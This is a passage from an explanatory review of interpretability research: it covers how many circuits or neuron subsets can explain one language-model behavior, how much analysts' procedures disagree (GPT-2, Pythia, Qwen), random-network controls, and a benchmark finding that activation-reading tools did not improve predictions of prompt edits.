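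Training with noisy inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic function. An explanation can evidently meet these criteria even when training has not built a mechanism for the task.

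They also trained a network on a task closer to a practical one, telling handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers have up to 128 neurons, too many for a full search, so they searched only the last part, which has three neurons per layer, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit through the early layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 as well. The ambiguity therefore remains when a small network is attached to a larger one and given real images. But the part they searched was still about as small as the XOR network, so the test provides little evidence about ambiguity within large layers.

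### From "Scar" to "Simba"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can understand most neurons in modern language models directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. One of its demonstrations uses a riddle about *The Lion King*, which Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, correctly answers with "Scar". When 18 neurons that an attribution graph had linked to *The Lion King* are removed, the model answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers are removed instead, that probability is 0.91.

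Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control. It remains unclear whether all 18 neurons were necessary, whether other neurons would have had the same effect, and whether the group matters for other questions. The essay does not report how Goodfire chose the group's size or what smaller parts of it do.

A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, and Yavuz did so in four small models. For each question, the group consisted of the six MLP neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six according to first-order attribution. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one particular alternative.

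### Neurons that matter but carry no answer

The first experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labeled A and B. Zeroing the 12 chosen neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effects of the individual neurons were almost perfectly additive. Zeroing the same group also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

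Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions instead of zeros, and the margin hardly changed, because these activations are nearly the same on every question. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53.

A small example shows why the two tests disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.5 on a question about France and 2.4 on one about Sweden, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the correct answer's margin. On the France question, setting the activation to 0 lowers the margin by 2.5, but replacing it with the value from the Sweden question lowers the margin by only 0.1. The margin depends on the neuron being active, even though the neuron doesn't indicate which city is the capital.

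As further evidence, the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the two options. A neuron with a nearly constant activation can't indicate which letter is correct, but may strengthen whatever answer the rest of the network has computed.

The random-neuron control revealed none of this, because most random neurons don't matter. Success on new questions was also misleading, because a signal present on every question will have its effect on every question. Replacing activations with those from comparable inputs is the more informative control, and Yavuz recommends reporting it alongside the random one. Merrill and Srivastava's patches from unrelated deceptive sentences served a similar purpose.

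### How few neurons change the answer

For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model first has to identify Simba, the bridge between the two steps, and then Scar. The three models tested could answer nearly all the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. They usually went wrong by stopping at the bridge, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set.

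Yavuz took questions that a model answered correctly and patched in activations from the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the first token of the bridge (the answer to that first step) then had a higher logit than the first token of the correct answer.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset: median (range) | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
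|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 (1 to 6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 (1 to 8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 (1 to 7) | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. Within the chosen groups, flipping an answer rarely took all 12, and in 8 of the 28 flipped cases a single neuron was enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons.

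In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two disjoint subsets (with no neurons in common) could each flip the answer on their own, so a researcher who found only one could have presented it as the group responsible. These counts are based only on the logits, because Yavuz did not have the models write out answers under these subsets. In Qwen, four different subsets of four neurons did produce a written "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons.

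Unlike the neurons in the capital-city experiment, these groups are tied to particular questions. Their effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question, but on other two-step questions, patching the same neurons with activations from the matching first step had only about 5% to 12% of the original effect. This counts against the idea that the neurons carry a general signal to stop after one step, since such a signal should work on any question.

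*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly found that ablating a task's own neuron circuit damaged the task far more than ablating another task's circuit, but that the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only a small part of each example's circuit. A short list of neurons that explains one answer may therefore explain little about another answer on the same task.

The neurons' contribution to "Simba" is less clear. Patching them raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, so the model did move toward the bridge. But patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by a median of 85% to 92% of the amount needed to bring it to zero, which is roughly half the effect of the matching patch. Part of the flip is therefore ordinary disruption of the correct answer, and Yavuz does not claim that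 the neurons represent only the bridge.

### Confidence and disjoint subsets

Disjoint flipping subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 cases with a margin of 4 or more. (A margin of 4 means that the correct token is about 55 times as probable as the alternative.) Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing the results for Qwen, and so calls this finding exploratory. The three models also share many questions, so the 28 cases are not independent, and the low-confidence questions may differ from the others in other ways.

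Arithmetic alone would produce such a link, with no difference in mechanism. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and two sets of five can have no neurons in common. If the margin starts at 3.5, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. In the real models, adding up the single effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, though the combined effect was only about 80% of the sum. Yavuz therefore treats uniqueness as a property of the whole test, including the margin, the threshold and the choice of candidates.

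The subsets also show something different from the XOR circuits. A perfect XOR circuit produces the output with the rest of the network absent, while a flipping subset changes the output with the rest of the network running. If two disjoint subsets can each turn "Scar" into "Simba", then "Scar" depended on both of them having their normal values. The "both" network from the earlier toy example behaves the same way, since disturbing either activation is enough to lose the output. This is not evidence of a backup route like the one in the "either" network, because a working backup would have preserved "Scar". The study therefore shows that there are often several ways to change an answer, but not that several mechanisms could each have produced the original one.

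### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues note that papers routinely describe finding "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one, and say this expectation may be wrong. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a model will do and helps people control it, even if many others would do as well. They suggest that this view resolves the dispute over dormant pathways, since Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on the grounds that it could predict and manipulate outputs.

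*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, applies standards of this kind. It evaluates a written description of a neuron by what another model can do with it. Using the descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Two differently worded descriptions could both pass these tests, which would be fine for many purposes.

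Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions, and use whichever is more convenient. Rival explanations of a neural network, however, often make different predictions about tests that nobody has run yet. In the capital-city experiment, "these neurons hold the capital" and "these neurons provide a constant signal" both predict that zeroing the neurons will hurt performance, but only the second predicts that swapping in values from another question will have no effect. A developer who believed the first and edited those neurons to correct one wrong capital could disturb every answer in that format.

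So uniqueness matters to the extent that the competing circuits differ in ways that affect what the researcher intends to do. Any of the 85 XOR circuits will do equally well for predicting a model's answers to ordinary questions, but the choice of circuit can determine whether a researcher succeeds in removing an unwanted behavior, since disabling one circuit may leave another that still works.

Stricter requirements for explanations could reduce the number of competing ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving anything out. A mapping that places "A or B" in one neuron would then also have to account for what the other candidate neuron does. They also consider validating each explanation by several criteria. They leave open whether a unique explanation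 is achievable, because exhaustive searches are computationally intractable in large networks and the assumptions that would guarantee uniqueness may be unrealistic.

### From toy networks to large ones

Networks with a handful of neurons may tell us little about language models. Méloux and colleagues agree that the differences are drastic but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. The number of explanations dropped when a network learned several tasks, which gives some initial support for that expectation, but it stayed well above one.

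A theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows how the problem could arise in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Suppose two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the logits, differing by at most 1 on any token, and the right answer's logit always leads by 3. Swapping one set for the other can shrink that lead by at most 2, so circuits built on either set give the same answers. The proof relies on a linear approximation of the network and assumes the two matching sets exist, so it can't establish how common they are. But Yavuz reports that the paper also found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in real language models.

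A more hopeful possibility is that the algorithm stays the same even when its location varies. Makou and colleagues found that their 75 circuits shared one core mechanism. They cite earlier work that followed circuits in the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, where individual components changed but the overall algorithm remained stable and tended to recur in models of different sizes. They also cite evidence that models can run several algorithms for the same task in parallel, so we can't assume this stability.

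Yavuz adds to this dispute by testing ordinary pretrained models on plain-English questions, using the kind of neuron group that a researcher might publish. In these models too, a successful intervention usually had alternatives, which makes it hard to dismiss non-uniqueness as a quirk of toy networks. But this does not confirm the XOR result in language models, because Yavuz tested ways of changing an answer and did not look for alternative circuits that compute it or for alternative algorithms.

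All the counts also apply only within a group of 12 preselected neurons. The selection favored neurons that had a visible effect on their own, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Even where every pair of flipping subsets shared a neuron, that neuron may have had a substitute outside the group. The experiments covered only the last token of the prompt, although a model may identify Simba at an earlier one. They also used only one random group per question as a control.

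The largest of the models had 1.7 billion parameters, and bigger ones may spread their answers over more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model must keep about 20 times as many neurons active on each token as the smallest to preserve its predictions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. A dozen neurons may therefore be too small a sample of a large model's mechanism, and the subsets that flip its answers may be larger or more numerous.

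Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons because Qwen3-32B did not fit in the available memory. Those neurons have 262,144 subsets, 64 times as many as a group of 12. On suitable hardware, researchers could probably still test every subset and find out how many of the 18 neurons were needed to change "Scar" to "Simba".

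## One behavior analyzed thousands of ways: do analysts find the same place?

The exhaustive searches counted how many explanations pass one fixed test, but researchers also choose the test. They decide how to alter the prompt, what to replace an ablated activation with, how to score a circuit, and what score it must reach. Most published circuits come from a single set of these choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analyzed one behavior using thousands of different sets to see whether they led to the same place in the network.

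The motive is legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. A circuit is an obvious candidate for that documentation, but it is of little use if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would have documented an incompatible one.

### Seven choices and a fixed rule

The study analyzes how GPT-2 small chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Mahale preregistered it, publicly committing to the options, calculations and success criteria before the main run. Every option comes from a published implementation.

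| Choice | Options | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | The quantity whose gradients score the edges |
| Ablation method | 7 | What replaces the values on removed edges |
| Corruption | 4 | How to build the altered prompt |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | How to measure a circuit's quality |
| Threshold | 3 | How good a circuit has to be |
| Prompt variant | 2 | How the sentences are worded |
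| Random seed | 5 | Which sentences enter the sample |

Two of the ablation methods don't use an altered prompt. The other five can each use any of the four corruptions, which makes 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations, and the whole grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

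Almost every specification that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, survived, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, did. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

A fixed rule, written as code in advance, turned each circuit into a short statement for the person overseeing the system. The statement places the circuit mostly in early, middle or late layers and calls it sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possibilities. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

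F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c the number that gave statement c. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five of them report early layers, three report late layers and two report middle layers. Then

F = 1 − (5·4 + 3·2 + 2·1) / (10·9) = 1 − 28/90 ≈ 0.69

and 69% of the pairs disagree. If nine statements were all equally common, F would be about 0.89.

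### Early layers or late layers

In the real study, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. Mahale had set 20% as the limit.

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common statements contradict each other about where the behavior happens, and they describe circuits of very different sizes. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with the small ones mostly in late layers and the large ones mostly in early layers. Even 1,000 randomly chosen edges touch all 156 heads and MLPs in the network, so calling a circuit of that size "early" may reflect the layout of the graph more than the behavior.

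When Mahale removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, 57.3% of pairs still disagreed. Comparing only circuits with the same number of edges brought this down to 27.1%, which is much lower than 73.2% but still above the limit. The remaining disagreement comes from circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, since at 5,000 and at 10,000 edges every circuit led to the same statement.

Size also affects the paper's most striking number, the 4% of edges shared by the median pair of circuits (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either). A circuit with 10 edges can share at most 0.1% with a circuit of 10,000, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller. Calculated from the sizes Mahale lists, the median would be only 5% even if every larger circuit contained every smaller one. So the median is almost no evidence of whether the analysts disagree. About a fifth of all pairs have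 equal size and could overlap completely, yet only 1% of pairs overlap by more than 80%, which is better evidence that the analysts do disagree.

Agreeing on one part of the procedure would not eliminate the disagreement. Holding the metric constant, the most influential of the seven choices, lowers the flip rate to 59.4%, and doing the same for any other single choice leaves it above 70%. Fixing the random seed lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. Rerunning an analysis with a new seed is the easiest way to check its stability, but here it would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

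However, the circuits are not arbitrary. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs gave different full statements, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. Across all sizes, the random sets appear more consistent, but only because large ones touch every component and so always give the same statement.

These results all come from one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had preregistered but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

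### Circuits that differ but work alike

Disagreement about edges would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing. Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialization for circuits that look specialized for different inputs but work about equally well on all of them. Their 75 Pythia circuits come from a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture, and ran the ACDC search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models.

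Two circuits from the same band in the largest model shared about 39% of their edges, and two from different bands shared 37%. Many edges appeared in the circuits of only one condition, but these edges help with copying in general, so they don't show that the network processes rare words differently. Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the edges specific to one condition to a core of edges found in all five, then measuring accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the edges came from.

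The shared core depends on how strictly one defines sharing. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring edges to appear in all five conditions leaves out any step where different searches kept different but equivalent routes, like a and b in the "either" network.

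To check that they could have detected separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore it and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating MLPs did the reverse, so the researchers knew before searching for circuits that the two rules used different parts of the model. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and transferred almost perfectly between runs, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect cleanly separated mechanisms, but a large pretrained model may mix its mechanisms in ways that are harder to detect.

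The coarser score, which keeps all of a node's outgoing edges, can hide how much the circuits vary. In the largest model, the strict core's accuracy was about 97% by this score, but about 12% with only the core's own edges. Someone using the coarser score would have concluded that the strict core was nearly the whole mechanism and missed the other edges the model needs, which vary from one search to the next.

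Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and again found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Mahale considers the possibility that the GPT-2 circuits are also interchangeable and rejects it. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two circuits agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

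κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated.

That conclusion is too strong for the large circuits, which are right about 95% of the time. Take two circuits that each get 95 of 100 prompts right. Their expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If their five errors fall on different prompts, they agree on 90 of the 100, and

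κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Both circuits do the task almost perfectly, so their kappa of about zero depends entirely on whether they fail on the same few prompts. Those failures may be close calls that any small disturbance could reverse. Makou and colleagues also report a kappa near zero for circuits from the same band, even though these circuits transfer almost perfectly from run to run. A low kappa therefore can't show that two circuits use different mechanisms.

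The smallest circuits have a different problem. With 10 edges, a third of the total, their accuracy is about 51%. If the score compares the two names in the sentence, as is usual for this task, that is no better than chance. These circuits may contain edges the model needs, but they don't perform the behavior alone, so it is unsurprising that they differ from each other.

Makou and colleagues avoided such circuits by choosing thresholds that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in an initial test. Their search method, ACDC, also helped because it tests edges one at a time with the edges it has already kept in place. Mahale used gradient methods that score each edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, which may not connect. When Makou and colleagues tried the gradient method EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes, the circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger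 models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

The most important difference between the studies is that Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the procedure the same, whereas Mahale changed the procedure. Two ablation methods measure different things about a network, so they can produce different circuits that are both correct. The Pythia results hint at this too, because how well a circuit worked depended heavily on the ablation. When Makou and colleagues replaced the values outside their circuits with zeros instead of values from altered prompts, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. With average values, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models. Neither change revealed a reliable advantage for edges on the condition they came from, so neither gave evidence of separate mechanisms.

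The task may contribute, since copying a repeated word is a very simple behavior, while choosing the right name involves name movers, their backups and heads that oppose them. No experiment has separated the effect of the task from that of the differences in method. One could do so by taking pairs of GPT-2 circuits that score above 90%, starting with the edges each pair shares, and testing every combination of the edges unique to each circuit, using the same prompts and the same ablation.

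The GPT-2 study shows that where analysts locate a behavior depends heavily on their procedure, but it does not establish that the procedures found different mechanisms.

### Noise in the edge scores

Some of the disagreement comes from sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with another sample. When they patched edges of GPT-2 small one at a time, with no gradient approximation, even the exact effects varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With EAP, which approximates these effects using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added more noise.

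Next, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each resample. On average across three models and three tasks, two of these circuits shared 56% of their edges. New prompts of the same kind and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with overlaps of 79% and 80%. Small errors in the scores matter because each edge is either included in the circuit or left out, so an edge just above the cutoff in one sample can fall just below it in the next.

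The choice of settings had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants of EAP and EAP-IG on a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completes a year with a later one. Five variants gave circuits that each differed from the full model's answer on 20% of examples, to the nearest percent, but two of those circuits shared less than 10% of their edges with the most typical circuit. On the name-choosing task, every circuit differed from the model on at least 69% of examples, so the circuits were too poor for their disagreement with each other to mean much.

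Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but it can't help analysts choose between a and b in the "either" network.

Coarser units look more stable. *CircuitKIT* (2026) used EAP-IG to select whole components instead of edges, in several model families and on two tasks, and found overlaps of 80% to 92% across three seeds. This is a weak test of stability, because the seed had little influence in the GPT-2 study either. The scoring method made a larger difference. On the name task, the same Pythia-1.4B circuit scored 0.91 with patching and 0.54 with zero ablation.

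### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Analysts can agree and still be wrong, because a method can return a plausible result every time even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which researchers applied standard methods to networks with random weights. Sparse autoencoders found features that people could interpret as concepts, maps of the important parts of an image looked sensible, and searches for circuits and algorithms also succeeded.

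The paper proposes a simple control. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and give each result a score T for how well the explanation fits. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 random copies, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. This control tests whether the method would report something even in a random network. The GPT-2 study instead used random sets of edges in a trained network, which tests whether the search selects edges better than chance.

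*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing. But they didn't significantly beat probes on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can probably learn which words go with good reviews without any help from BERT's training. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the ones on random copies.

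A third test had a more positive result. The researchers used Pythia-160M's activations on place names to predict latitude and longitude. The model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up before the first layer, alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore contribute to the prediction, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

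The choice of random network depends on the claim. Randomizing everything tests whether training mattered, and randomizing everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. Neither test can distinguish between rival explanations of a trained network, because a circuit with only *a* and a circuit with only *b* would both outperform the random copies.

### Reporting a set of locations

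Researchers can address sampling error by repeating the search. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80%. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This can take a lot of computation. Finding their 75 copying circuits, including the search for suitable thresholds, took about 736 hours of GPU time. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that the circuit would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the example set.

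Analysts could agree on a circuit and still learn little about the specific behavior they are studying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components recurred reliably across examples of a task. But these circuits overlapped heavily with the circuits for other tasks, and ablating them damaged those tasks just as much as the original one.

Instead of choosing one circuit, researchers can report how often each edge appears. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, where the cutoff for pruning is arbitrary. The method prunes one graph under B different settings and gives each edge e the score

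s(e) = (the number of settings that keep e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the core, those with a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 are contingent, and the rest count as noise. If each setting were simply looser than the last, the core would equal the strictest version, so Parekh combines strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges, and vice versa.

On short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than all the versions combined. Patching the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer moved the output 57% as far toward that answer as patching the nodes of all the versions. Patching an equal number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. The graph is built only once, so the extra computation is negligible, but the scores measure only how robust an edge is to the choice of cutoff. An edge with a score of 1 can still disappear with a different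 transcoder or a paraphrased prompt.

Mahale proposes a broader rule for legal filings. The analyst lists every defensible choice, runs them all and reports the share that gives the most common statement. That share must be at least 80%, even under the loosest of the tolerances considered. In GPT-2 small, the share was 41.1%. Under this rule, a regulator need not decide which procedure is right, but the analyst can raise the share by listing fewer choices or making the statement vaguer. A statement that the behavior occurs "somewhere in the network" would always pass, and the vaguest statement in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

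Scoring each edge separately also loses information. Suppose an analyst runs ACDC on the "either" network many times, testing a and b in random order. Each appears in about half of the circuits, so both score about 0.5 and the core is empty. The scores don't show that every circuit contains exactly one of the two. For cases like this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits. Here, the analyst would report that either route is enough and that the evidence doesn't favor one. A developer who wants to remove the behavior would then know to disable both.

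## Predicting what would change a behavior: a test of tools that read activations

One way to compare explanations that fit the same behavior is by what they predict. Someone who knows why a model made a mistake should be able to say which changes to the prompt would prevent it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this standard to test three interpretability tools on behaviors that nobody had planned or implanted. They built an automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), to find such behaviors and measure what changes them. The work comes from Anthropic and its fellows program.

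### One coding error in four steps

CHIVE starts by sampling 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of which come from real conversations with chatbots. One prompt, given to Google's Gemma-3-27B, was a request to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) can therefore return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

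Next, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question about each behavior, and another model answers that question for every response from then on. In this case, the question is whether the response gives the wrong range. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses.

An agent then investigates the cause by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring the rate again. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments per behavior. For Gemma's error, they included the following:

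| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what the parameters really do | 73% |
| Request to find bugs | 43% |

The names cause Gemma's error mostly when both are present. Renaming either one removes most of the error, much as disturbing either activation in the "both" network removes the output.

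In the last step, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's written explanation, and only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go into the test. Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat these explanations as correct, and this case shows why. The agent considered whether Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. It called the idea refuted because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs, even though that request had halved the error rate and so clearly mattered.

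The test therefore relies only on the measured rates. Each item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The test leaves out edits in between, such as the request to find bugs. With 30 responses per rate, the standard error of a difference is at most about 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be noise. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, because each describes an edit the investigating agent thought worth trying. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

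### Three tools, no improvement

Claude Opus 4.8 served as the predictor. It read the transcript and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of an activation, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild that activation.
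- The sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each token the predictor chose, with a description of each.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. To check that the result did not depend on Opus, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors.

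| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The difference from Opus's baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

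They tried several ways to get a better result, but none worked. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's descriptions of every token at once, in case it had been choosing the wrong ones. They also tested Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and all 4,433 Gemma claims from before filtering.

The baseline also left room for improvement. When Qwen reasoned in writing, the predictor scored 0.87 from the transcript alone, but only 0.78 on the claims it was unsure about, and the tools didn't help there either. Still, nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

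### Descriptions without the causal link

The tools did affect the predictor, changing its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims. To explain the tools' results, Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But the predictor could already see both in the transcript, and needed to know whether that part of the prompt caused the behavior. The descriptions stated this causal link for only three (0.6%) of 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior. Searching the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%.

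Vaguer clues were more common. A judge found at least one supporting the link for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the baseline's predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

When no link was stated, the predictor tended to predict that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

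This inference succeeded in one example and failed in another. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned that limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that it wouldn't help to remind Gemma that a chatbot has to reply in natural language. In the second, Gemma turned the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" into a story about secret charity. The description at "Crew" mentioned only an old television show, so the predictor concluded that the word didn't matter, but replacing "Crew" with "Fans" eliminated the charity story.

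A description can also point to the wrong cause when more than one explanation fits the output. In a task involving the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore expected the lookup to continue after an edit to an unrelated tool's default setting. But Gemma had found the name in that setting, and changing it stopped the lookup.

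The training objective helps explain why such descriptions fall short. If h is an activation and ĥ is its reconstruction from the text, then, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

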